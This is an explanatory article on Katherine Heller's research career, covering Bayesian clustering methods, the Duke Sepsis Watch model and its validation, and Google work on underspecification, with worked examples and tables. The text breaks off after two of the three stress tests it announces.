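# Katherine Heller: a career from Bayesian machine learning to responsible AI at Google Research

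## Education, postdoctoral work and Bayesian methods for clustering

Katherine Heller is a machine-learning researcher working on responsible AI at Google Research, mainly on health, fairness and robustness. She trained in Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probability. Her early papers concern clustering, which means sorting data into groups of similar items without knowing the groups in advance. Her later work includes a sepsis detection system at Duke University and, at Google, research on models that fail in use despite passing their tests.

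Heller earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and in applied mathematics and statistics from the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 2000, and a master's in computer science from Columbia University in 2003. She then moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Zoubin Ghahramani, a specialist in Bayesian machine learning, supervised her thesis, *Efficient Bayesian Methods for Clustering* (2007), and David Blei and John Shawe-Taylor examined it. Her Google Research staff biography lists two postdoctoral fellowships, one in engineering at the University of Cambridge, funded by the EPSRC (the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences), and one in Brain and Cognitive Sciences at MIT, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to her entry in The Org, a directory, she was at Cambridge from February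 2008 to December 2010 and at MIT from January 2011 to July 2012. She joined Duke's statistics faculty in August 2012 and Google in September 2018.

### Prior, posterior and marginal likelihood

Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability θ. The prior, p(θ), expresses what one believes about θ before any toss; a uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed tosses D for a particular value of θ. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the belief about θ after the tosses:

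p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator, p(D), is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the model's possible parameter values, weighted by the prior. Under the uniform prior, two heads have a marginal likelihood of ∫θ² dθ = 1/3. A head followed by a tail has a marginal likelihood of ∫θ(1 − θ) dθ = 1/6.

A model in which the coin is fair gives either sequence a probability of 1/4, so it scores lower than the adjustable coin on two heads and higher on the mixed pair. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets and therefore scores worse than a simple model on data the simple one already fits. Heller uses this property throughout the thesis to choose between clusterings without overfitting (mistaking noise for structure).

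The integral has no exact solution for most complicated models. Heller worked mainly with the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian for continuous measurements and the Bernoulli for yes-or-no data. Each has a matching "conjugate" prior. With this prior, the posterior has the same form as the prior, and the marginal likelihood can be calculated from simple counts or averages using a formula.

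### Bayesian hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering arranges data in a tree, with single points at the leaves and larger groups towards the root. The traditional method starts with each point in its own cluster and keeps joining the two closest clusters until one remains. The user has to choose a distance measure, which is awkward for images or text, and the method doesn't determine where to cut the tree into groups. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering*, Heller and Ghahramani (2005) kept the bottom-up procedure but replaced distance with a comparison of marginal likelihoods.

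The algorithm starts with one tree per data point. For every pair of trees it weighs two hypotheses about D, the points that the pair would contain after a merge. Under the first, all of D came from one cluster with one unknown set of parameters. Under the second, D contains two or more clusters, divided in one of the ways that the two subtrees, as they stand, already allow. Write L and R for the points in the left and right subtrees, and π for the prior probability of a single cluster. The probability of the data under the merged tree is then

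p(D | tree) = π · p(D | one cluster) + (1 − π) · p(L | left subtree) · p(R | right subtree)

and the posterior probability of the single-cluster hypothesis is

r = π · p(D | one cluster) / p(D | tree)

The algorithm merges the pair with the highest r and repeats until one tree remains. The user can then cut the tree wherever r falls below 0.5, because separate clusters are more probable there. Earlier merges have already computed the two subtree probabilities, so a single multiplication accounts for every finer grouping the subtrees allow.

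The prior π also builds up from the leaves. Every leaf starts with d = α and π = 1, where α is a "concentration parameter": the larger it is, the more clusters one expects. For a merged tree with n points,

d = α · (n − 1)! + d(left) · d(right), and π = α · (n − 1)! / d

A small example uses two coin tosses as the data points and tests whether both came from the same coin. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias and α = 1, d = 1 + 1 = 2 and π = 1/2. If both tosses are heads, the marginal likelihood is 1/3 for one shared coin and 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 for two separate coins. So r = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7, and the tosses are clustered together. For a head and a tail, the marginal likelihood for a shared coin is only 1/6, so r = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4) = 2/5, and the tosses remain in separate clusters.

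Given two heads and a tail, the algorithm merges the heads first. It then joins the tail, because it always builds a complete tree, but r for that merge is 4/11. Cutting the tree at that merge leaves the heads in one cluster and the tail in another.

The formula for π comes from the Dirichlet process mixture, a standard Bayesian model with no limit on the number of clusters. The model adds points one at a time. After N points, the next one joins an existing cluster of size m with probability m/(N + α) and starts a new one with probability α/(N + α). An exact calculation must sum over every way of partitioning the data. There are 15 ways for four points and 4,140 for eight, so statisticians usually use random sampling instead. Heller and Ghahramani's algorithm sums over only the partitions that fit its tree, which number 5 for a balanced tree of four points and 26 for one of eight.

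The tree leaves out some partitions, so its total, after rescaling, cannot exceed the true marginal likelihood of the Dirichlet process mixture. Heller and Ghahramani proved this lower bound for any binary tree. In the three-toss example, the exact value is 15/144 and the tree gives 11/144. The missing 4/144 comes from the two groupings that pair one head with the tail.

To evaluate the trees, Heller and Ghahramani ran the algorithm on data whose true classes were known and measured "purity". One picks a point at random, then another of the same class, finds the smallest subtree that contains both, and records what fraction of that subtree belongs to their class. Purity is the expected value of this fraction, and a perfect tree scores 1. They compared the algorithm with three traditional methods, which define the distance between clusters by their nearest points (single linkage), farthest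 points (complete linkage) or an average.

| Data | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Average linkage | Bayesian hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.599 | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.282 | 0.465 |
| Spam email | 0.598 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.728 |
| Handwritten digits 0, 2, 4 | 0.545 | 0.654 | 0.742 | 0.807 |
| All ten digits | 0.224 | 0.299 | 0.342 | 0.393 |
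| Glass samples | 0.478 | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.467 |

On 800 newsgroup posts about baseball, hockey, cars and space, the Bayesian tree first split the collection into groups of 354 and 446, one about sport and the other about cars and space. Average linkage separated one post, then two, then one more, and left the other 796 together. The traditional methods all used Euclidean distance, which may explain part of the gap. The Bayesian method depends on a similar choice, that of the model, and Heller and Ghahramani suspected that their Gaussian model fit the glass data poorly.

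They also listed the algorithm's weaknesses. It is greedy, meaning that it never revisits a merge; it returns a single tree with no measure of uncertainty about that tree; and its running time grows with the square of the number of points. In the thesis, Heller proposed a faster version that builds a tree on a small random sample, sorts the remaining points into the two top branches, and repeats the process inside each. Yang Xu, Heller and Ghahramani studied the approximation in 2009. Their abstract, in the University of Cambridge's *Publications* list, reports substantially tighter lower bounds than variational methods, the main fast alternative to sampling, and a further improvement from combining several trees. In the same year, Richard Savage, Heller and colleagues released the algorithm as a software package for gene-expression data and tested it on data from *Arabidopsis* plants under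 stress.

### Rose trees

The 2005 algorithm joins exactly two trees at every merge. If fifteen points are interchangeable, the binary tree still has to put them in some order, usually by adding one point at a time, and a reader may mistake that order for a finding. In *Bayesian Rose Trees* (2012), Blundell, Teh and Heller raised this objection to Heller's own method and answered it by allowing nodes to have any number of branches.

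Their algorithm still works from the bottom up but can merge two trees in three ways. A "join" places both under a new node, as before. An "absorb" makes one tree a child of the other's root, and a "collapse" combines the two roots into one. The algorithm chooses the pair and operation that most increase the probability of the data relative to leaving the two trees separate.

One synthetic example has three groups of fifteen similar points. A cascade of binary splits over one group allows 15 partitions, since splitting can stop at any level. Three cascades joined by a binary top allow (15 · 15 + 1) · 15 + 1 = 3,391 partitions. A flat node allows only two partitions of a group, with the points all together or all apart, so three flat nodes under the same top allow (2 · 2 + 1) · 2 + 1 = 11. The rose tree with 11 partitions had the higher marginal likelihood.

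The prior has to favour the flat tree for the method to choose it when it should. Blundell and colleagues set π = 1 − (1 − γ)^(b − 1) for a node with b branches, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This gives the single undivided cluster the prior weight of the partitions that a cascade would have added. The method gives up the link to the Dirichlet process, because a rose tree covers fewer partitions and its lower bound can therefore be no better than the binary tree's. They accepted this because they wanted a smaller set of partitions.

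Rose trees had higher average marginal likelihoods than binary trees on all five data sets in the main comparison. On the ten digits, however, most of the gain came from a change of prior: the log marginal likelihood rose from −4429 for the original algorithm to −3966 for a binary version that fixes π at γ, and then to −3954 for rose trees. On the newsgroup data, rose trees improved on that binary version by 6 units, with standard errors above 100. The stronger argument for rose trees is that people can interpret them without being misled.

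### Bayesian Sets

Sometimes a person already knows a few members of a group and wants the rest. Google Sets, a web tool of the time, completed lists in this way by an undisclosed method. Ghahramani and Heller (2005), in *Bayesian Sets*, treated the task as "clustering on demand" and ranked every item x in a collection against a query set Q by the score

score(x) = p(x | Q) / p(x)

The numerator is the probability of the item if it comes from the same cluster as the query, averaged over the cluster's possible parameters given Q. The denominator is the item's probability before any query. Without the division, some items would rank high for reasons unrelated to the query. For example, a short string is more probable than a long one under most models.

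The score becomes very cheap to compute for binary data, where each item is a row of ones and zeros. A film, for example, can have a 1 for every viewer who rated it above three stars. The model treats each feature as an independent coin toss, with a conjugate prior whose two parameters, a and b, act like counts of earlier ones and zeros. If k of the N query items have a given feature, that feature receives the weight

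q = log[(a + k) / a] − log[(b + N − k) / b]

and the log score of any item is a constant plus the weights of the features it has. With all the items stacked as the rows of a matrix X, a single multiplication of X by the list of weights scores the whole collection. In sparse data nearly all entries are zero, and zeros cost nothing. The text of the Grolier encyclopedia gave a matrix of 30,991 by 15,276 with about half of one per cent of its entries filled, and a 2005 laptop answered a query in 1.1 seconds.

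A feature that the query items share also gets more weight when it is rare in the collection. Ghahramani and Heller set a = 2m and b = 2(1 − m), where m is the feature's average frequency in the collection. Suppose two query items share a feature that half the collection has. A candidate with that feature then scores 3 times as high as an otherwise identical one without it. If only one item in a hundred has the feature, the factor is 101. This is why the query "Bush", "Nixon", "Reagan" can return Republican presidents, while "Bush", "Putin", "Blair" returns the world leaders of the day.

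Ghahramani and Heller showed 30 people unlabelled results from Bayesian Sets and Google Sets for six queries. Between 81.5% and 96.7% preferred Bayesian Sets, depending on the query. For *Gone with the Wind* and *Casablanca*, Google Sets' results included *Ernest Saves Christmas*. The comparison was limited because the two systems searched different data and the test covered only six queries. Google Sets did very well when the list already existed on the web, as with the colleges of Cambridge University. Bayesian Sets had no rule for how many items to return.

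The company Xyggy later adopted the method, and its founder, Dinesh Vadhia, described it with its inventors on a technology blog. *Information Retrieval Using a Bayesian Model of Learning and Generalization* (Vadhia, Ghahramani and Heller, 2010) presented it as a search tool modelled on the way people learn concepts from a few examples. A reader named Dan tested Xyggy's patent search by entering "regression" together with four patents on the regression of tumours. Six of the top twelve results concerned statistical regression. Vadhia replied that the demonstration used only bibliographic data, about a tenth of the available text, and that richer features would help. Dan attributed the results to the method ignoring interactions between words. The formula does ignore them, because it adds each feature's weight separately, so the combination of "regression" and "tumour" adds nothing further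 to the score unless an engineer supplies the pair as a feature.

He also doubted that the system learned categories at all, and thought it was closer to a cue that helps an expert recall a category learned long before. Heller answered that people do generalise from one or two examples, if imperfectly. She wrote that someone who is unsure whether a whale is a fish still knows something about fish.

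### Overlapping clusters and the postdoctoral years

The methods so far assume that each item belongs to one cluster, but a film can have two genres and a gene can have several functions. Heller and Ghahramani's infinite overlapping mixture model (2007) lets a point belong fully to several clusters, with no limit on the number of clusters. It multiplies the distributions of those clusters together, so the point tends to fall where all of them give it a reasonably high probability. The partial membership model, which Heller published with Sinead Williamson and Ghahramani in 2008, allows fractional membership instead. If two Gaussian clusters of equal width are centred on 0 and 10, an ordinary mixture model would place each point near one centre or the other, whereas a point with 30% membership in the first and 70% in the second has a distribution centred on 7. In the thesis, Heller applied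 the model to the roll-call votes of US senators.

At Cambridge she worked with Shakir Mohamed and Ghahramani on a Bayesian form of principal component analysis, a technique that summarises many variables by a few, for data such as counts and yes-or-no answers. The same three later compared ways of finding sparse explanations, in which most factors have no effect. L1 regularisation, the popular choice, penalises every coefficient and so shrinks the useful ones along with the rest. A "spike-and-slab" prior gives each coefficient some chance of being exactly zero and shrinks the others little. According to the abstract in the University of Cambridge list, spike-and-slab predicted better in the 2012 comparison, even with limited computing time.

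In 2010, Williamson, Heller, Chong Wang and David Blei introduced the focused topic model. Topic models describe each document as a blend of themes, and the standard Bayesian version assumed that a theme common across a collection would also take up a large share of each document containing it. The focused topic model separates how common a theme is from how much of a document it takes up, so a rare theme can still dominate the few documents where it occurs.

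Heller's second line of work was on how people form categories. In *Hierarchical Learning of Dimensional Biases in Human Categorization*, Heller, Sanborn and Chater studied why people prefer to sort things along certain dimensions when many others would work as well mathematically. The three returned to the subject more than a decade later with Joseph Austerweil in *REFRESH* (2021).

During the MIT fellowship, Heller and Ghahramani worked with Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths, psychologists at Berkeley, on what makes one item a good representative of a set. Their 2011 paper, *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database*, extended an existing psychological measure from samples to single items and showed that the result is formally related to the Bayesian Sets score. They used the extended measure to predict which images best represent various sets and compared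 the predictions with people's judgements. In the earlier trial against Google Sets, people had only chosen which list they liked better.

Heller also held a $157,084 NSF award from 2011 to 2013 for Bayesian models of social interaction, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. One project predicted who would email whom and when, and grouped people by how they answered one another. In *Modelling Reciprocating Relationships with Hawkes Processes*, Blundell, Heller and Beck developed a model of this kind, in which one event can raise the chance of another in reply. The other project followed students in a college dormitory, using smartphones to record who had been near whom and health surveys to record symptoms. It used recent contacts to predict how likely each student was to fall ill.

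## Duke University and the sepsis detection system

Heller's main post at Duke, from 2012, was in statistical science. Duke's faculty page gives her title there as assistant research professor. She also held appointments in electrical and computer engineering, computer science, neurobiology and neurology. An NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, supported her part in the sepsis research.

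Some of her Duke work continued the earlier study of social interaction. She told the interviewer Tara Chklovski that she had looked at how people influence one another on Twitter, in controversial Supreme Court cases and at Federal Reserve meetings. In another project, Heller tried to detect online bullying. She could collect tweets with bullying hashtags, but some might be about a film on bullying, and plenty of real bullying has no hashtag. The focus gradually shifted to working out who had started a thread and what unseen events had led to it.

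Her medical work also used Bayesian methods for data that arrive over time. Hospital staff test patients at irregular and often long intervals, and she wanted to estimate what happened between tests.

### The 2017 model

Sepsis is a destructive reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. Its symptoms resemble those of many other conditions, so even experienced clinicians struggle to recognise it early. Duke's hospital used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for a few measurements outside their normal range. NEWS isn't specific to sepsis, and nurses cancelled 63.4% of its alerts.

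In *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier*, Futoma, Hariharan and Heller (2017) used 49,312 Duke admissions from an 18-month period. The records covered 34 physiological variables (5 vital signs and 29 laboratory tests), 35 facts known on admission, such as age and existing illnesses, and 8 classes of medication. Nearly every patient had vital signs on record, but some laboratory tests appeared in only 2–4% of admissions. Nobody records when sepsis begins, so the team defined it as the time when a patient had at least two persistently abnormal vital signs, a blood culture, and a laboratory result that suggests organ failure. By this definition, 21.4% of admissions involved sepsis.

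The model has two parts. The second is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It needs a complete set of values at regular intervals, and the first part, a Gaussian process, supplies them. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Given a few measurements, it estimates the value at any other time and says how uncertain that estimate is. A "multitask" Gaussian process handles all 34 curves together, using this formula:

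cov(f_m(t), f_m′(t′)) = K_mm′ · e^(−|t − t′| / l)

Here f_m(t) is the true value of variable m at time t. The covariance between one variable at one time and another variable at another time is K_mm′, which expresses how the two variables vary together, multiplied by an exponential term that shrinks as the times move apart. The length scale l determines how quickly a measurement loses relevance. The model learns K and l from the data and allows for random error in each measurement.

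In an example with two variables scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, l equal to four hours, and no measurement error, a reading of 2 for the first variable at noon gives an estimate of 2 · e^(−1) ≈ 0.74 for 4 p.m. The variance of that estimate is 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86, close to the variance of 1 without the reading. If the second variable has K = 0.8 with the first and nobody has measured it, its estimate at noon is 1.6, with a variance of 0.36. A routine vital sign can therefore help the model estimate the result of a blood test that no one ordered.

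Every hour, the network receives the 34 estimates, the admission facts and a count of the medications given in the past hour, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. Futoma and colleagues included medications partly because a doctor's orders show what the doctor suspects.

The team drew ten possible sets of curves from the Gaussian process, passed each to the network, and averaged the results. Passing only the best estimates would have discarded the uncertainty. Suppose the network gives a risk of 0.9 if a value is above a limit and 0.1 if it is below. If the best estimate is just below the limit, but there is a 45% chance that the true value is above it, the best estimate alone gives a risk of 0.1, whereas the average is 0.45 · 0.9 + 0.55 · 0.1 = 0.46.

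Training follows the same logic. A loss function penalises wrong predictions, and the algorithm looks for the parameters that minimise the expected loss, summed over patients:

Σ E[loss(f(D), o)]

D stands for the network's inputs, f(D) for its prediction and o for whether the patient developed sepsis. The expectation is over the possible curves under the Gaussian process. The algorithm adjusts both parts of the model at once, so the Gaussian process learns curves that help predict sepsis as well as fit the measurements. An average stay of 122 hours involves more than 4,000 estimated values, and the computation needed for exact sampling grows with the cube of that number. Futoma and colleagues used the Lanczos method, a faster approximation, but each pass through the training data still took about 10 hours.

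They tested the model on a tenth of the admissions, which they had kept out of training. About 4 hours before sepsis, it caught 85% of cases (its sensitivity), and 64% of its alarms were right (its precision), or roughly one false alarm for every two true ones. At the same sensitivity, NEWS gave five false alarms for every two true ones.

Two measures summarise performance across all alarm thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity (also called recall). The full model's AUROC was 19.4% higher than that of NEWS, and its AUPRC was 55.5% higher. Compared with a network of the same size without the Gaussian process, the gains were only 4.3% and 11.1%. That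 network carried the last measurement forward, or used the average if there was none. Most of the advantage over NEWS therefore came from the network and its much richer data.

### Sepsis Watch in the emergency department

Duke clinicians proposed a sepsis project in October 2015, and it began in April 2016. According to Duke Health, hospital physician Cara O'Brien led the team. Mark Sendak, a physician who leads data science at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, worked on the system with her. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model became part of Sepsis Watch, the hospital's system for detecting sepsis and managing its treatment. Heller was one of the paper's 27 authors and had moved to Google by then.

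An earlier alert system had worn staff out without improving outcomes, so the team sent the new alerts to a small group of rapid response nurses, who watched the whole emergency department remotely on a tablet. The model updated each patient's risk every hour, and a separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the sepsis criteria. A black card marked those patients, and a red card marked those at high risk. The model could not start treatment. For either card, the nurse read the patient's chart and telephoned the emergency physician. If the physician agreed that it was sepsis, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list and tracked the tests and drugs due within three and six hours.

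For three months before the launch, Sepsis Watch ran on live data but was not used to guide care. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, and the team agreed to limit high-risk alerts to four an hour for one nurse. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk. The system went live at noon on 5 November 2018. Sendak and colleagues estimated that it took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and clinical fellows. The team spent much of the final month building relationships between nurses and emergency physicians, who had rarely dealt with each other. The lead statisticians had little contact with frontline staff during that month.

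The first version that Duke deployed left out the Gaussian process, which had given the model a principled way to handle missing data. Sendak and colleagues described the decision as a trade-off against engineering effort and reported a "minimal reduction in performance", without figures. In the 2017 comparison, the Gaussian process had appeared to contribute only a small part of the gain. Later versions of the model also gave the network a record of which measurements staff had taken in each hour, information that the simple network in the 2017 comparison had lacked. Because a decision to order a test is informative about the patient whatever the result, these indicators may have replaced some of what the Gaussian process provided.

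Nurses and physicians differed over the system's value. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The nurses trusted its accuracy and preferred it to NEWS. The physicians were less convinced, and several thought it would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with less experience of sepsis. They complained of missed cases, false alarms and calls that interrupted their work. One said that every order for a blood culture brought a call within the hour. A blood culture is one of the three criteria that define sepsis for the model, so the model partly predicts whether a doctor will suspect an infection, and a doctor who already suspects one may not need the warning.

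Heller told Chklovski that she found working with the medical school difficult because doctors cared about the patient in front of them, while she cared about where medicine was going. She expected predictive algorithms to become common because "they do a lot better than human judgement".

### How well the model predicts

Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, tested the version with the Gaussian process under conditions closer to hospital use. Futoma designed and ran the models, and Heller was a co-author. The team trained the models on data from patients admitted through Duke's emergency department in 2014 and 2015, and compared seven methods at an average of three alarms an hour. There were 17.9 cases of sepsis a day among the test patients. The last column below is calculated from the others, using 72 alarms a day.

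| Method | AUROC | Cases caught early per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process and recurrent network | 0.88 | 10.5 | 15% |
| Random forest | 0.836 | 10.1 | 14% |
| Cox regression | 0.849 | 9.48 | 13% |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 8.0 | 11% |
| SIRS (clinical score) | 0.756 | 5.76 | 8% |
| NEWS (clinical score) | 0.619 | 3.03 | 4% |
| qSOFA (clinical score) | 0.481 | 2.21 | 3% |

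At this setting, the median warning came 5 hours in advance. The model clearly outperformed the clinical scores, but it led a random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, by less than half a case a day.

Precision was also far below the 64% reported in 2017, probably mainly because the test was different. In 2017, Futoma and colleagues evaluated the models at a fixed time before sepsis or, for other patients, before discharge. Bedoya and colleagues divided each stay into 12-hour blocks and counted a false alarm for any block with a high score and no sepsis after it, which gives a model many more chances to be wrong. The precision of NEWS, which had not changed, also fell from about 29% to 4% between the two studies.

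The team then applied the model to 39,786 emergency visits from March to August 2018. It again outperformed the other methods, and its AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.943. Bedoya and colleagues attributed the rise to the different mix of patients. The earlier group consisted of admitted patients, 19.0% of whom developed sepsis. The rate fell to 6.4% in the new group, which included people who went home from the emergency department. Many of the additional patients were at obviously low risk, so the model could easily rank them below the septic ones.

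*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a later external test of the model in Ohio, on 205,005 visits to Summa Health's four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. Heller was not an author. The move to Summa involved a distribution shift, meaning that the data the model was used on differed from the data it was trained on. Distribution shift became one of Heller's main subjects at Google. The results by site come from the study's 2024 preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, which describes the model as a recurrent neural network and does not mention a Gaussian process.

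| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.83% | 0.919 | 0.252 |
| Barberton | 3.70% | 0.906 | 0.248 |
| Wadsworth | 1.92% | 0.928 | 0.216 |
| Green | 1.05% | 0.960 | 0.177 |

The Green department had the best AUROC and the worst AUPRC. This can happen because AUPRC falls as sepsis becomes rarer and AUROC does not. At Summa's overall rate of 3.38%, 10,000 visits would include 338 with sepsis and 9,662 without. A threshold that catches 80% of the septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others would produce 270 true alarms and 966 false ones, for a precision of 22%. If half of the 10,000 had sepsis, the same two percentages would give 4,000 true alarms and 500 false ones, for a precision of 89%. AUROC depends only on the two percentages, so it would be the same in both cases, but AUPRC depends on precision and would be lower at Summa's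 rate.

Precision matters more to a nurse because it determines how many calls are wasted. At a threshold of 0.6, the model caught 84% of cases at Akron City with a precision of about 20%, an average warning of 4.2 hours and 29 alerts a day. Elsewhere, the preprint gives 7 alerts a day at 20% precision, which can't be right because the department had more than six sepsis cases a day and 7 alerts at that precision would catch between one and two of them.

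Valan and colleagues concluded that the model maintained its performance in a new setting. They compared Summa's overall AUROC of 0.92 with an original figure of 0.83, although their methods section gives 0.882 and 0.943 for Duke. The fairest comparison is with 0.943, which also came from all emergency visits, and it implies a slight decline. That is still a good result for a model not retrained on local data. Three of the authors worked for Cohere Med, which had licensed the model from Duke. Bedoya and colleagues list Heller among the model's inventors.

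Low precision is common among sepsis models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluates the current model from Epic, a supplier of medical record software, on 227,091 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but its precision was low and it produced many alerts.

### Whether patients benefited

Accurate warnings help patients only if they lead to better or earlier treatment. Futoma and colleagues had expected a randomised trial, but Duke registered a study (NCT03655626) that would compare patients before and after the launch, with no control group. Sendak and colleagues explained that a few specially trained nurses could not easily treat some patients with the system and others without it. The main outcome was completion of the "bundle" of tests and treatments that Medicare, the US public insurer, recommends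 for sepsis. A copy of the registration on Trials.co, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists an enrolment of 32,003 patients and a completion date of 5 July 2019. Neither that copy nor the 2026 copy at ClinicalTrials.Veeva shows results.

Sendak and colleagues reported that 856 of 1,377 patients with sepsis, or 62.16%, received antibiotics within three hours. Those patients came to the hospital between March and August 2018, before Sepsis Watch launched, and the figure was a baseline for later comparison. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly presents it as evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care, even though the same sentence in the review places the figure before the system's implementation.

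The best evidence of a benefit comes from Duke itself. In the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, a project team member wrote that, according to Medicare data, completion of the three-hour bundle had doubled during the pilot compared with the average of the previous two years. In the baseline that Sendak and colleagues published, 50.91% of patients had received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. Doubling that rate would exceed 100%, so the Medicare figure must be based on different patients or criteria. Even if the rate did double, the hospital had also trained its staff, assigned nurses to follow up on missing treatments and begun weekly compliance reports. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from that of these other changes, and this one doesn't measure any change in deaths.

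### Surgical risk and multiple sclerosis

Heller worked with several of the same colleagues on Pythia, a set of machine-learning models that identify high-risk surgical patients. Kristin Corey was the first author and Sendak the last author of the 2018 paper in *PLoS Medicine*, a retrospective study at a single site. The study used data extracted automatically from electronic health records, and the sepsis team prepared its 86 variables the same way. Bedoya and colleagues also cited Pythia as evidence that a model trained on a hospital's own records can outperform one trained on national data. This supported Duke's decision to build its own sepsis model, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using that model elsewhere.

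Her work on multiple sclerosis started from a different gap in the data. People with chronic diseases spend most of their time at home, and hospital records don't cover that time. Heller told Chklovski that she had developed an iPhone app for people with the disease and that her group was also turning to wearable sensors to collect data more continuously. She hoped to use the data to make predictions about individual patients and about the wider population with the disease.

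## Google Research and models that pass their tests but fail in use

The Org lists Heller's Duke post as ending when she moved to Google in September 2018, but she seems to have kept a tie to the university for at least another year. That December, the technology site Packt Hub described her as an assistant professor at Duke and a research scientist at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups at the time. In December 2019, Fortune's *Sexual harassment issues highlighted at a leading A.I. conference* still gave both affiliations.

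Heller is a research scientist in "Human-Centered AI" and leads the Context in AI Research (CAIR) team, according to *Context in AI Research* (2025), the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's notice for a talk in September 2025. Her undated Google Research profile lists her under Responsible AI and as a member of the CAIR team.

CAIR began with health and later widened its scope. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Heller (2023) described projects at every stage of building a system, from collecting data to gathering user feedback. Some continued her Duke research on multiple sclerosis. The team extended MyStudies, the US Food and Drug Administration's open-source platform for building clinical-study apps, and tried it out with a prototype survey app called MS Signals. In a separate study with Duke's neurology department, models used data from mobile apps to predict severe symptoms up to three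 months ahead. Heller called the predictions accurate but gave no figures.

Much of the team's modelling work concerns models that do well on their tests but fail in use. One cause is a "shortcut", a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose most of the patients with fluid around the lungs in a set of chest X-rays are old. A model can score well by detecting signs of age, but it will tend to miss the condition in young patients.

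### Underspecification

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) argued that this test is not enough, because a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on it but behave differently in use. They call such a procedure underspecified. Alexander D'Amour, a Google researcher, was the first of the paper's 40 authors, and a first version appeared in 2020.

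A hospital ward might measure the same quantity with two devices, whose readings x₁ and x₂ always agree in the training data. A model estimates the true value as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Because the readings are equal, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. If the second device then breaks and reads 0 while the first correctly reads 2, the model's estimate is 2w₁, which can be anything from 0 to 2 for weights between 0 and 1. More data from before the fault wouldn't help, because the devices agree there too.

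In this example, the model's final weights depend on chance. Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. Because the two inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays the same. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an estimate of 1.4 after the fault. Starting weights of −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.4.

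D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. They trained a model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If all the copies failed in the same way, the fault was probably in the data or the type of model. If only some failed, the training procedure could produce a good model but didn't ensure that it would.

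*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises the image experiment, in which the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The copies had practically the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with added faults such as pixelation or motion blur. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. That may amount to only a few percentage points, because the spread on clean photographs was so small. Still, a copy's result on one kind of fault was a poor guide to its result on another, so a developer couldn't pick the most robust copy with a single test. The team found a similar pattern in 30 larger models that shared their initial training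 on 300 million images and differed only in the random seed for the final stage.

One of the medical experiments used photographs of the retina, taken with several types of camera, to detect eye damage from diabetes. One type of camera was missing from the training data, and copies that performed about equally well on the standard test differed more on photographs from that camera. In a second experiment, on skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable, but accuracy for patients with particular skin types depended on the seed. In a third, on acute kidney injury, the seed affected how much the models relied on the patient's physiology and how much on hospital operations. A similar concern applies to Sepsis Watch, which uses doctors' orders as evidence, because doctors elsewhere may order differently.

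The retina and skin models were research prototypes, and the team had validated them only on randomly held-out data. D'Amour and Heller pointed out that guidelines for reporting medical studies already covered validation on outside data, the kind of test that Duke's sepsis model later underwent in Ohio. The experiments therefore show what the standard test can miss, but they don't measure how often finished medical products fail.

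D'Amour and colleagues proposed adding "stress tests" of three kinds:

- A stratified test reports results separately for each group, such as patients with each skin type.
- A shifted test uses data from changed conditions, such as a new camera.
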